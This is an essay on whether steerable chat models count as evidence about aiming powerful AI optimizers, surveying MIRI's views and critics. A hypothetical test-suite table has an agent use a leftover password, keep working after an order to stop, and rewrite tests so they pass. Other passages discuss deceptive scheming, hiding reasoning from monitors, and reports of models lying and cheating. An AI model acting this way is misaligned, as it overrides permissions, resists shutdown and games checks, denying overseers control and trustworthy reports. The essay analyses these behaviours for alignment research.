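# Whether language models are the kind of system that claims about aiming AI concern

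## The claim about aiming an AI, and the evidence from chat models

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Some alignment researchers have long held that most of the difficulty is in making a powerful AI pursue any chosen goal at all, which they say nobody knows how to do, rather than in choosing a good goal. Aimability is how far developers can make an AI pursue a goal they chose, whatever that goal is.

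The best-known holders of this view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Since 2023, critics have cited chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, as evidence against the view, because these models are capable and mostly do what people ask. The strength of this evidence depends a good deal on what a chat model is and how it comes to behave as it does.

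### How developers make chat models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text, most of it by human writers, through the network and adjust its internal numbers so that it puts more probability on the token that came next. They minimise the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for helping people, but a network can't predict medical advice or a family quarrel well without learning a lot about medicine and families. This kind of training, in which the model learns to reproduce examples, is called imitative learning.

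A network that has only been through this stage may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use human judgement as a training signal, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, summarizes RLHF as training on raters' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert shows why judgement is so useful here by comparing two chat models' responses to the same request, a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Writing a formula for a good goldfish poem would be hard, but saying which of two poems is better is much easier. Developers typically train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chat model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

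Developers have recently relied more on outcome-based reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. No person has to approve the intermediate steps or have written anything like them, so the model can learn methods that appear nowhere in human text.

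An agent can use the same network as a chat model. A chat model answers and then waits for the user, mostly within a single conversation. To make an agent, developers write a program that gives the model a task and carries out the action the model proposes, such as a web search or a file edit. The program then gives the model the result and prompts it for the next action, repeating this until the task ends.

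### What Soares claimed

Nate Soares of MIRI had long told people that most of alignment was pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than working out where to point it. Some of them misunderstood him, so in February 2023 he published *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* to clarify the claim. He warns at the top that he does not intend it as an argument for the claim.

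Soares expects that the first minds people build will, by default, be a pile of kludges with no separate part that counts as "the goal". What such a mind eventually does will depend on how it reflects on and resolves its internal conflicts, and its makers won't be able to predict it. He disowns the simpler picture in which any practical AI has a clean internal slot for one objective, and the central challenge is to put your own objective there before chance fills it with something else. He thinks that building a mind with even a rough goal slot, one that remains stable while the mind thinks about itself, would itself take a mastery of cognition. He considers people exceedingly unlikely to get there if they just try whatever produces a working mind and never filter for approaches they can understand and aim.

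He also believes that a full superintelligence will have sorted out its internal mess and will at least behave as if it were oriented around a particular goal, but that by then it will not let anyone change that goal. Before that stage, he says, if an AI can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to talk about it as pursuing an objective, even while it is still a mess inside.

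A pleasant chat model with no tidy goal inside it is therefore consistent with Soares's view, since it looks like the early tangle he describes. He worries about what happens when a tangle becomes strong enough to rework itself, so good behaviour today counts against his view only to the extent that it gives some reason to expect the behaviour to survive that process. This should also make the view's defenders a little uneasy, because a view that fits well-behaved and badly behaved chat models equally well gets no support from either.

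### The diamond maximizer

To show what he means by aiming, Soares points to an older puzzle. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how one would specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and a rich, complicated environment. The problem appeared on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and alignment. Diamond is a convenient goal because physics can define it crisply, as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score for a whole history *h* of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state:

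U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ 1[atom i has bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms] dτᵢ

Here i runs over all carbon atoms, τᵢ is the time measured by a clock moving with atom i, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.

The set-up removes both the complexity of human values and the shortage of computing power. Arbital's page then lists the remaining difficulties. The agent has to locate "carbon atom" inside whatever theory of physics it arrives at, and that theory may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to the programmer's concept. It also has to stay stable when it reflects on and alters itself, and the same problem arises with any helper agents it builds. If nobody can write this program even with unlimited computing power, the complexity of human values can't be the whole problem.

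Soares uses the puzzle to draw attention to how hard it is to organise cognition cleanly around something like a goal slot. He complains that people respond with training schemes that, for all they know, might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He had made the same complaint about a plan by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who expects training to leave a network with many preferences, which he calls "shards", that are triggered by different situations. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares notes that the problem was never to build an AI that makes a little diamond. Turner answered that he had not claimed to solve the maximization problem, and he defended a different step. Suppose an agent mostly chooses by asking whether a plan leads to more diamonds. If it considers adopting a new, stable set of goals that leaves out diamonds,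 it will notice that this leads to fewer diamonds and decline. On this argument, a preference can survive while the agent's goals settle. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it starts from an agent whose preference for diamonds is already strong and already about diamonds, and MIRI doubts that training can reliably produce such an agent.

### Aiming and choosing a goal

The puzzle also separates aimability from the choice of a good goal, since a perfectly aimed AI could fill the universe with diamond, which would be terrible. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a forum writer who posts as Roko suggested calling the choice of goals "goalcraft" and complained that "alignment" had come to cover both subjects. He compared the distinction to car design, where an engineer can design a good engine without any opinion about where the driver should go or how to navigate there.

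Roko's definition of aimability is easier to satisfy than Soares's. Roko asks for systems that do what the creator, developer, owner or user intends, and a chat model that correctly interprets a clumsy request and carries it out is a decent example. Soares asks for a goal that stays fixed while the system reflects, changes and comes under pressure, and a single helpful conversation tests hardly any of that. People on opposite sides of the argument over chat models often have different definitions in mind. Roko thought it quite likely that Yudkowsky had been wrong about how hard aiming is.

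### What GPT-4 was supposed to show

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people soon began asking whether MIRI should change its mind about alignment. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, summarizes the case that it should, in what he admits is a rough caricature. Yudkowsky once wrote about a genie that, when you wish for your mother to be out of a building, throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. According to the argument, language models turned out to be fairly safe genies that do what you mean, so MIRI should conclude that alignment is easier than it thought.

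Barnett's own argument is narrower and concerns what MIRI called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, with roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. He collects passages to show that MIRI treated this as hard. In one, from a 2017 talk, Soares retold the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has an enchanted broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett says that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that anyone can ask it and read the answer. He claims that MIRI expected two difficulties, specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that the first has turned out easier than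 MIRI made it sound. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he says repeatedly that MIRI never thought AIs would fail to understand them.

MIRI answered that the hard part had always been making an AI care about what people value. Barnett's post quotes Soares recalling the old argument that of course the AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He sees getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences as separate problems. Complexity still matters on this account, because the more complicated the target, the less likely training is to produce exactly the right preference by luck.

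Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied in the same thread that preferences are much harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about one subject will tend to fail at others, so training for general competence corrects it, whereas an AI that values the wrong things does no worse at astrophysics. His example was an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that. In training it acts just like an AI that wants diamonds, so nothing selects against it.

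A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward the right action, the pressure on preferences is as real as the pressure on facts. This is a fair description of post-training and partly explains why chat models behave as well as they do. It doesn't address the pi case, where both AIs give the same answers. But that case assumes an AI that already has its own goal and behaves well to achieve it. Whether current training produces such systems is an empirical question that the example can't settle.

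One commenter crudely summarized Barnett's suggestion for using a model that knows good from bad. A short piece of code could call GPT and ask it what's good, so the target would no longer take much information to specify. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Bensinger replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask the same question is also short, and nobody thinks that it solves part of the alignment problem. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning. They seem right about the phone, but this leaves open whether a powerful system would keep consulting the model and acting on its answers, which again depends on whether the system cares about what's good.

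MIRI's Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early. Yudkowsky said the rise of language models made him slightly more optimistic about success, because ordinary sentences might end up playing a central part in how an AI thinks, but that the opacity of deep learning had made him much less optimistic.

Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, took a position that I find more defensible than the flat statement that GPT-4 doesn't care.

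He wrote that current language models do care about our preferences and their own guardrails, and that the problem was always to get powerful AIs to care robustly. He meant that they should have no competing concerns, generalise correctly, and not break down under far more optimisation pressure, for instance when someone runs them for a long time inside a working agent. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that nobody could trick into ignoring its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. This version of the claim doesn't require any assumption about a model's inner life, and people can test parts of it.

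A year later, Barnett restated his main idea more plainly. As he remembers it, people who worried about AI around 2015 imagined a system that would rigidly follow the goal you gave it to a disastrous extreme. Language models instead usually do what the user meant. This describes chat models well, and it is evidence of aimability in Roko's sense.

### The inference since then, and the reply

Some researchers now draw a much bigger conclusion than Barnett did. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Part of the case rests on pretraining. Garriga-Alonso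 says training on human text yields something that understands human values fairly innately, a claim MIRI would grant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further and says models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining.

The dispute is over that step. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanlike concepts might get tangled up with whatever drives an AI, but deny that a jumble of such concepts would make a good set of drives for a superintelligence. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, answers from experience that models still come out nice even though developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning.

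Many people who like how current models behave still worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models pretty well aligned and explains why he fears later ones may not be. His colleague Jan Leike told the publication Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Aschenbrenner gives the usual reason for concern, which is that RLHF depends on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. One can hold this worry about the supervisors without any view on whether chat models have goals.

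MIRI's defenders also discount the evidence from chat models because of the kind of system they are. One commenter under Barnett's post imagined an exchange between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that the real problem is the powerful optimizer with coherent preferences that somebody will eventually build. The optimist replies that people are already training AI systems to aim at modest tasks, so a theory that rules this out must be wrong somewhere. The pessimist predicts that the method will fail once systems make plans that humans can't supervise. Another commenter, Max H, observed that a language model by itself only outputs probabilities for the next token. He thought any agency would lie in the repeated calls to the model and the program around it, and he wanted to see a roughly human-level agent before saying that an AI has values in a meaningful way. Soares expects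 that a system able to carry out long, hard tasks will also want things.

According to this reply, chat models are not coherent long-horizon optimizers, meaning they don't hold one stable set of goals and pursue distant outcomes despite obstacles. Their steerability is therefore little evidence about whether anyone could aim a strong optimizer, a system that can bring about hard, distant outcomes despite obstacles and opposition.

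Is that a principled distinction, based on properties that people could look for in a real system, or can its defenders use it to exclude any AI that behaves well? If it is principled, what properties would an agent, or a model with heavy outcome-based training, need to have before its behaviour counted as evidence?

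## The reply that chat models are the wrong kind of system

Writing the reply out in steps makes it easier to judge whether the distinction is principled. Nobody in the dispute gives it in exactly this form, but it is close to what most of them mean.

1. The claim that aiming an AI is hard concerns strong optimizers. (Not empirical. Soares of MIRI set the scope himself when he wrote of "powerful cognition".)
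2. A system can bring about hard, distant outcomes despite obstacles only if it keeps pursuing a fairly stable set of goals. (Partly a matter of definition, partly empirical.)
3. Chat models don't pursue a stable set of goals in this way. (Empirical, and a new model could make it false.)
4. Whatever makes strong optimizers hard to aim comes with that kind of pursuit, so chat models would be easy to steer whether or not strong optimizers are hard to aim. (Empirical, and nobody can test it directly before strong optimizers exist.)

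Therefore the steerability of chat models is little evidence about whether anyone could aim a strong optimizer.

People mostly argue about premise 3, since anyone with access to a chat model can form an opinion about it. Premise 4 is more doubtful. Strong optimizers may be hard to aim partly because training rarely gives a network quite the goal its trainers intended. If so, weak systems could easily have the same defect, and the good behaviour of chat models would then count against the claim even though they aren't strong optimizers. Premise 2 matters because, if it is false, developers might get everything they want from systems that resemble chat models, and evidence from chat models would be relevant after all.

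Defenders of the reply give three reasons for thinking that chat models are the wrong kind of system, and these reasons lead to different predictions.

### A different class of system

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, gave the most absolute version of this reply in December 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the general abilities of a person). He proposes discussing the matter without the word "AI", because people use it for two subjects. The traditional worries are about powerful artificial agents that, like people, model the world and choose actions for their consequences, but have more processing power and different values. The reassuring findings are about whatever current machine-learning methods produce. He thinks that people who apply findings about language models to superintelligence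 assume, without much evidence, that these two groups of systems overlap. Nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in a shooting game from around 2000 to learn how a language model works, although both are called AI.

Ruthenis bases his picture of the dangerous systems on human beings. People can steer the world toward their goals, and in his view more intelligent people do it much better. People can also plot and deceive, and the clever ones are better at that too. Their values are complicated, and reflection can lead them to strange conclusions far from their basic instincts. Groups whose values differ only slightly have often been vicious enemies, as the history of heresies shows. So systems with these properties are possible, and Ruthenis sees no reason to think that humans are the most capable ones there could be. Humans and some human collectives are the only members of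 this class that anyone has observed.

He then considers language models. Optimists had argued that these models contain no hidden planner, which would pursue its own outcomes in the world behind a helpful front, and that their training could never produce one. Ruthenis thinks that the optimists are right about this, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. Write G for "is generally intelligent in the way people are" and P for "can plot in secret":

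Optimist: language models have G (or will get it with scale) and lack P, so G doesn't bring P.

Ruthenis: G brings P, and language models lack P, so language models don't have G.

Both inferences are valid, and both start from the absence of plotting, so that absence can't decide between them. The choice depends on whether one is more confident that language models are on the way to general intelligence or that general intelligence includes the ability to plot. Ruthenis's evidence for the second claim is humans, a single species that also shows a good deal of loyalty and concern for strangers. He says the burden of proof is on those who think the language-model approach leads to general intelligence, since they're claiming to have more or less worked out how cognition works. But "anything generally intelligent can plot" is also a sweeping claim about how cognition works, so he carries a similar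 burden.

He predicts that as long as developers keep the current training setup, they could make language models a thousand times bigger without any risk that one develops agency and ends the world. He also predicts that these models would never invent whole new fields of science by themselves, because he believes the same limitation keeps them safe and restricts their abilities. He expects that somebody would eventually find an approach that removes this limitation, and the traditional worries would then apply in full. He fears that the change could look like a small tweak, and that developers would go on trusting the new system because the old ones had been safe.

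That fear also makes his version hard to apply. If a small tweak can take a system out of the safe class, people need some way of telling when this has happened, and he doesn't provide one. In the comments he acknowledged that language models with slight changes and a program around them may no longer be "mere" language models. Today's agents have such a program around them, and developers have given many of them a lot of outcome-based training, so it is unclear whether they belong to the safe class.

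### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised two objections in the comments under Ruthenis's post. The first was that AIs don't have to be qualitatively smarter than people to transform the world. Perfectly aligned systems as smart as humans, but cheap and a hundred times faster, could do far more alignment research in a year than people have done so far. Greenblatt expects real human-level systems to have substantial alignment problems. He thinks AI control, which means methods for safely getting work out of an AI that may be trying to cause harm, could still be very useful for them.

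His second objection concerns where an agent does its planning. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through the network. Greenblatt sees nothing that strongly rules out agents that are powerful overall even if each forward pass is too weak for serious planning. Such an agent would have to plan in written text, where people could read it. If it also couldn't hide messages to itself in innocent-looking words, most stories about secret scheming wouldn't apply to it. He estimated a chance of around 15% that AI will automate research and development while its forward passes remain this weak.

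Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, because writing out intermediate steps lets these networks compute things that they can't in a single pass. Someone else was more pessimistic and expected ordinary training to reward models for concealing their reasoning. He also guessed that designs that no longer reason in text would arrive at about the same time as general intelligence.

Ruthenis answered that an AI able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences isn't a coherent idea. Greenblatt basically agreed, and explained that his imagined agent does reason about consequences, but does so in words. In his comment, Ruthenis also said he had a hunch that turning language models into general intelligences by having them reason in text would probably need too much computing power, so new architectures would get there first. He mentioned the constant failures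 of AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, but agents have improved so much since 2023 that those failures no longer support his hunch.

Ruthenis defines his class by two properties that people happen to have together, skilful planning and the ability to keep the plans to oneself. Greenblatt describes a system that plans skilfully but can't keep its plans to itself. This is a weak point in the class argument, because if such systems are possible, finding no hidden plotting in a language model doesn't show that it can't become a powerful planner.

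Greenblatt also thought the title's phrase "Nearly No Data" was pretty overstated, because researchers should be able to get significant data about aligning general intelligence from current AIs. He thought careful experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, might be a better way to get that data than watching ChatGPT. He would accept the weaker claim that ordinary chatbots show no sign of catastrophic misalignment but that this isn't much evidence about catastrophic misalignment in more powerful systems, though he didn't find that claim very original.

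Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate and that he may have wanted a catchy one. He said his main point was that the computations in today's models may not include all the important dynamics of a general intelligence, so it would be bold to assume that such an intelligence will have the same limitations. He agreed that current training provides some data on how optimisation pressure and reinforcement work. Greenblatt said this seemed reasonable.

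The claim they agreed on is considerably weaker than the title, and it also differs from the reply in one respect. The claim Greenblatt finds acceptable is about the absence of catastrophe. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals are, so the absence is very little evidence about those goals. Chat models can be steered across a huge range of requests, and this could be somewhat better evidence.

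### Not strong enough yet

A month before Ruthenis, Soares answered critics who kept asking when those who had expected "agents" would change their minds, given that language models didn't seem to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he replied that the models' lack of wants and their poor performance on long tasks were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means only reaching the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about inner states.

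He calls the gap "quantitative rather than qualitative" and says it is already closing. A chess program has a little of this kind of wanting if it reliably steers the board toward checkmate however its opponent moves. His argument does not exempt language models. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if people build it with anything remotely like modern methods. Ruthenis, by contrast, thinks language models of any size are safe.

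Soares therefore predicts that wanting will grow along with the ability to do long tasks. He says an AI that succeeded at such tasks without more wanting would be "an extreme surprise". He also predicts that the AI will rarely want exactly what its developers intended. An obliging chat model that can't finish a large project fits both predictions, but an agent that completed very hard projects while pursuing exactly the goal its developers chose would be evidence against the second.

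If current language models differ from strong optimizers only in degree, the weight of the evidence they provide about strong optimizers should be a matter of degree too. A commenter under Soares's post said that current language models do want things when people prompt and train them appropriately, especially inside a program that runs them in a loop, and that wanting is a spectrum. Anyone who accepts this should already count a steerable agent as slight evidence about strong optimizers, and a stronger steerable agent as somewhat better evidence. Soares can consistently say that the evidence so far is weak, but not that it has no weight until some threshold and full weight afterwards.

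### The wrong kind of training

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AIs that learn the way brains do, argues that the difference lies in how a system gets its abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he says that today's models get their competence mostly from imitating human text, and that they pick up humanlike habits in the process. He accepts that the observation "Claude seems basically nice" (Claude is Anthropic's chat model) is "nonzero evidence" for feeling good about current language models. He doesn't extend this to future ones, because he expects developers to rely less on imitation and more on training that rewards success.

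So he predicts that behaviour will get worse as outcome-based reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. He thinks this has begun, and cites heavy users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat much more than earlier ones. He expects superintelligence to behave far worse. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from February 2026, he argues that only consequentialism can take an AI far beyond its human-made training data. By consequentialism he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Somebody might add this to language models, or invent a different kind of AI that has it from the start. He expects a ruthless system in both cases unless there are theoretical advances in alignment. When the imaginary optimist in his dialogue objects that he has no evidence, he replies that there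 is none "either way", at least of the kind the optimist wants.

One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning's growing share of training should make Byrnes less certain that abilities come from imitation. The commenter added that a smarter optimist might argue that a model that starts from human imitation could become a planner and keep humanlike goals. Byrnes expects the influence of imitation to fade away if a system keeps learning for long enough. Neither had a test that would settle the question.

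These views differ most clearly about two hypothetical models with equal ability on long tasks, one of which gained that ability through much more outcome-based training. Byrnes expects that model to lie and cheat more. Soares's argument gives no reason to expect a difference, since it ties wanting to what a system can do and not to how it learned. For Ruthenis, what matters is whether either model has crossed from one class into the other, a change he thinks people could easily miss.

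### An argument that would apply to any system

Defenders of MIRI's view often add that good behaviour can't show what an AI really wants. Byrnes gives a version of this argument, close to Bensinger's example of the AI that wants digits of pi, in which training that rewards nice behaviour equally favours a model that will stay nice and one that will betray people at the first opportunity. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's mostly helpful AIs to human ancestors, who might have looked most of the time as though they cared about eating healthy meals. A related comparison is between a language model and an alien actress, who could play a kind person without being one. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the doubter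 Simplicia, Simplicia says she didn't find this comparison compelling.

The argument that behaviour never reveals goals doesn't depend on what kind of system a chat model is. It would apply just as well to an agent that had run a company honestly for ten years. Anyone who relies on it therefore can't also promise that real evidence will arrive once agents are strong enough. A defender who dismisses chat models because they aren't optimizers, and later uses this argument to dismiss a well-behaved optimizer, has switched arguments. Under the second argument, the properties that chat models lack are irrelevant.

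Without qualification, the argument is also too strong. People infer lasting kindness from kind behaviour all the time, and are usually right, because they know roughly how other people come to be kind. Byrnes makes the same inference about current language models, because kind people in internet text seldom turn into callous schemers when the situation changes, and a model that mostly imitates such text probably won't either. On his account, behaviour is evidence if one knows what produced it. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations helps as well. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that instruction-following already "generalizes far" in current systems and that Claude doesn't come across as a pile of heuristics. This evidence is the right sort, though fairly soft, since much of it comes from personal experience with the models. It counts against a model having only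 learned to produce nice answers to familiar prompts, but it doesn't rule out a very patient deceiver, which would also follow instructions in unfamiliar situations.

### How far chat models should move anyone

Probability makes the disagreement easier to see. Let H be "aiming a strong optimizer is hard" and E be "chat models are steerable". Somebody might start with P(H) = 0.7, and a critic would probably start lower. A commenter under Ruthenis's post thought the traditional view had aged badly, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI would come from training networks on human thought. But the starting point matters less here than how likely E is under H and under not-H.

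Suppose that chat models would very probably be steerable in either case, with P(E | H) = 0.9 and P(E | not H) = 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H | E) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.63 / 0.915 ≈ 0.69

P(H | not E) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.085 ≈ 0.82

Steerable chat models lower this person's confidence by about one percentage point, while unsteerable ones would have raised it by about twelve. If steerable chat models would instead have been rather surprising given that aiming is hard, with P(E | H) = 0.4, then P(H | E) = 0.28 / 0.565 ≈ 0.50, which is a large change. In the table, P(E | not H) stays at 0.95 and only P(E | H) varies.

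| P(E given H) | Confidence in H after seeing E | Confidence in H after seeing not-E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Whether the reply succeeds depends on P(E | H). Premise 4, in effect, is that P(E | H) is close to P(E | not H).

Taken literally, Ruthenis's title belongs in the top row, where neither good nor bad behaviour by chat models is evidence about H. Somebody who holds this strict class view therefore shouldn't cite an unhinged chatbot as a warning. Anyone who does cite one must hold a view in one of the lower rows, where good behaviour counts at least a little against H.

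The second row also shows that misbehaviour can fairly count for more than good behaviour, because the two changes balance once each is weighted by its probability. The person in the example expected E with probability 0.915, and the small fall multiplied by 0.915 equals the large rise multiplied by 0.085. So anyone who would be alarmed by bad behaviour has to be slightly reassured by its absence.

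But misbehaviour raises confidence in H only if it is more likely when H is true than when H is false. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the regular mishaps of chat models support their view. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the behaviours they list are rare and distinctly human, such as the antisemitism of a chatbot that took on a Hitler persona, and so fit "human drives" better than alien ones. If models would produce such episodes by imitating the uglier parts of human writing, whether or not aiming is hard, then P(not E | not H) is closer to P(not E | H). If P(not E | not H) in the second row is raised from 0.05 to 0.09, misbehaviour raises the probability of H only from 0.70 to 0.72.

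Treating E as yes-or-no is also too crude. People have observed one mixed record, in which chat models mostly do as users ask and occasionally go badly wrong. It would be a mistake to dismiss the good part as expected and therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and then count each mishap as a separate surprise. With so many conversations, some mishaps were nearly certain under both hypotheses.

Hindsight can inflate P(E | H), because people who have seen steerable chat models may say they expected them all along. If Barnett correctly remembers what people who worried about AI expected around 2015, many of them would then have put the probability well below 0.9. They may still have a good reason to raise it now, since few people in 2015 expected AI abilities to come from imitating human text. Byrnes's account of imitation is such a reason, and it isn't only a way to protect H, because it also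 implies that more outcome-based training should make behaviour worse, which people can check.

P(E | H) also depends on which system E describes. Even if aiming is very hard, it wouldn't be surprising for a model to interpret a clumsy request correctly and write the email. It would be more surprising for an agent to stay on the goal its developers chose through weeks of setbacks, with many chances to drift, so P(E | H) should be lower for such an agent. For the agents people already use, how much lower it should be depends on how persistently they pursue a goal.

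## Long tasks and persistence toward a goal

Soares's reason for setting chat models aside is easier to check than Ruthenis's, because he ties wanting to the ability to finish long tasks, which people can measure. If he is right, agents that finish longer tasks should also stick more stubbornly to a goal.

### From obstacles to wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that long tasks are hard because nobody can see the whole situation at the start and plans keep going wrong. In a large engineering project, a supplier may go bankrupt, or a part that worked in the laboratory may crack in the cold. To finish, people have to notice what went wrong, find a way round it and return to the same target instead of taking up a new aim after each setback. Soares thinks an AI would probably have to do this too. Such persistence already counts as wanting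 in his behaviourist sense, so he finds the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological.

He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. People might then start to talk about its goals, even without a theory of what was going on inside it.

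In an earlier comment, which another reader quoted in the discussion under the post, Soares had rejected the idea of avoiding all this by asking an AI for a complete plan and leaving people to carry it out. A complete plan for a research project would need a branch for every possible experimental result, with the conclusions already worked out for each, and it would be far too big to write. Even in chess, no program can list all its moves before the game, so it has to look at the board again after each reply. Something therefore has to keep reasoning as the results come in, and on his account people have to align that reasoner.

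Soares separately predicts that an AI will rarely want exactly what its developers intended, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in the conditions of the time these wants led them to leave many descendants. The later invention of birth control showed that humans had never been trying to spread their genes in particular, though aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were. Soares expects an AI's target to be a similar mix of things that went along with success in training. If such an AI is also very good at getting past obstacles, it will treat its makers' attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

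### A failing test suite

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to get a software project to pass its tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works. The agent finds that a package the software depends on is missing. Later an administrator revokes the agent's permission to change one of the folders, and finally the programmer orders the agent to stop. The table gives two possible responses to each event, with invented figures for the chance that the tests eventually pass.

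| Event | Leave the obstacle in place | Get round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing package | Report it and give up: 0 | Install the package: 0.9 |
| Revoked permission | Ask for it back and wait: 0.4 | Use a password left in another file: 0.8 |
| Order to stop | Stop: 0 | Keep working in the background: 0.8 |

An agent that always picks the action with the best chance of success will get around the obstacle each time. Installing the package is competence, and an agent that gave up there would be useless. Using the password and continuing after the order to stop are unwanted persistence. Soares argues that these behaviors are related because in each case the agent finds whatever stands between it and passing tests and looks for a way past it. The chance of passing gives the agent no reason to treat the programmer differently from the package, so it would need a further preference about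 what people want or allow.

The agent could also rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the software does. The programmer wanted working software, but the agent aimed for passing tests, which usually go along with working software. Soares describes this sort of mismatch in his separate claim, and it can occur even in an agent that stops immediately when told to.

In a review of Soares's post, Byrnes calls the link between long tasks and wanting a duality. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to reach distant goals by themselves, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company are disappointed. He sees a similar duality between finding unconventional solutions and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

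### Wanting what the prompt asks for

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that an AI able to do long tasks need not want things in the sense that makes AI dangerous. A system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, and it may do equally well if somebody asks about Y instead. He agreed that language-model agents already returned to a target after setbacks. But if the prompt sets the target, people can change the target by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of wanting. In the example, the same model might work just as resourcefully to delete the test suite if the programmer had asked for that.

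Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes along with it. In his view, this tendency grows with general competence and has no special connection to long tasks, so every new language model provides some evidence about it.

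Greenblatt gave an example of how a system might do long tasks without wanting their outcome. Suppose people want an AI to achieve something over six months and train it by having a person rate how useful its actions seem in each hour of work. The AI would more likely come to want the rater's approval than the six-month result. He compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run and keeps redirecting the work. People wrote the prompts and the surrounding program for the agents of 2023 and could read an agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning.

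A commenter who broadly shared Soares's view answered that an agent would indeed be "super safe" if it wanted whatever its prompt said and people could read its wants, but it would still want things. The post's title claims only that long tasks and wanting go together. Whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question, which he proposed to argue about afterwards.

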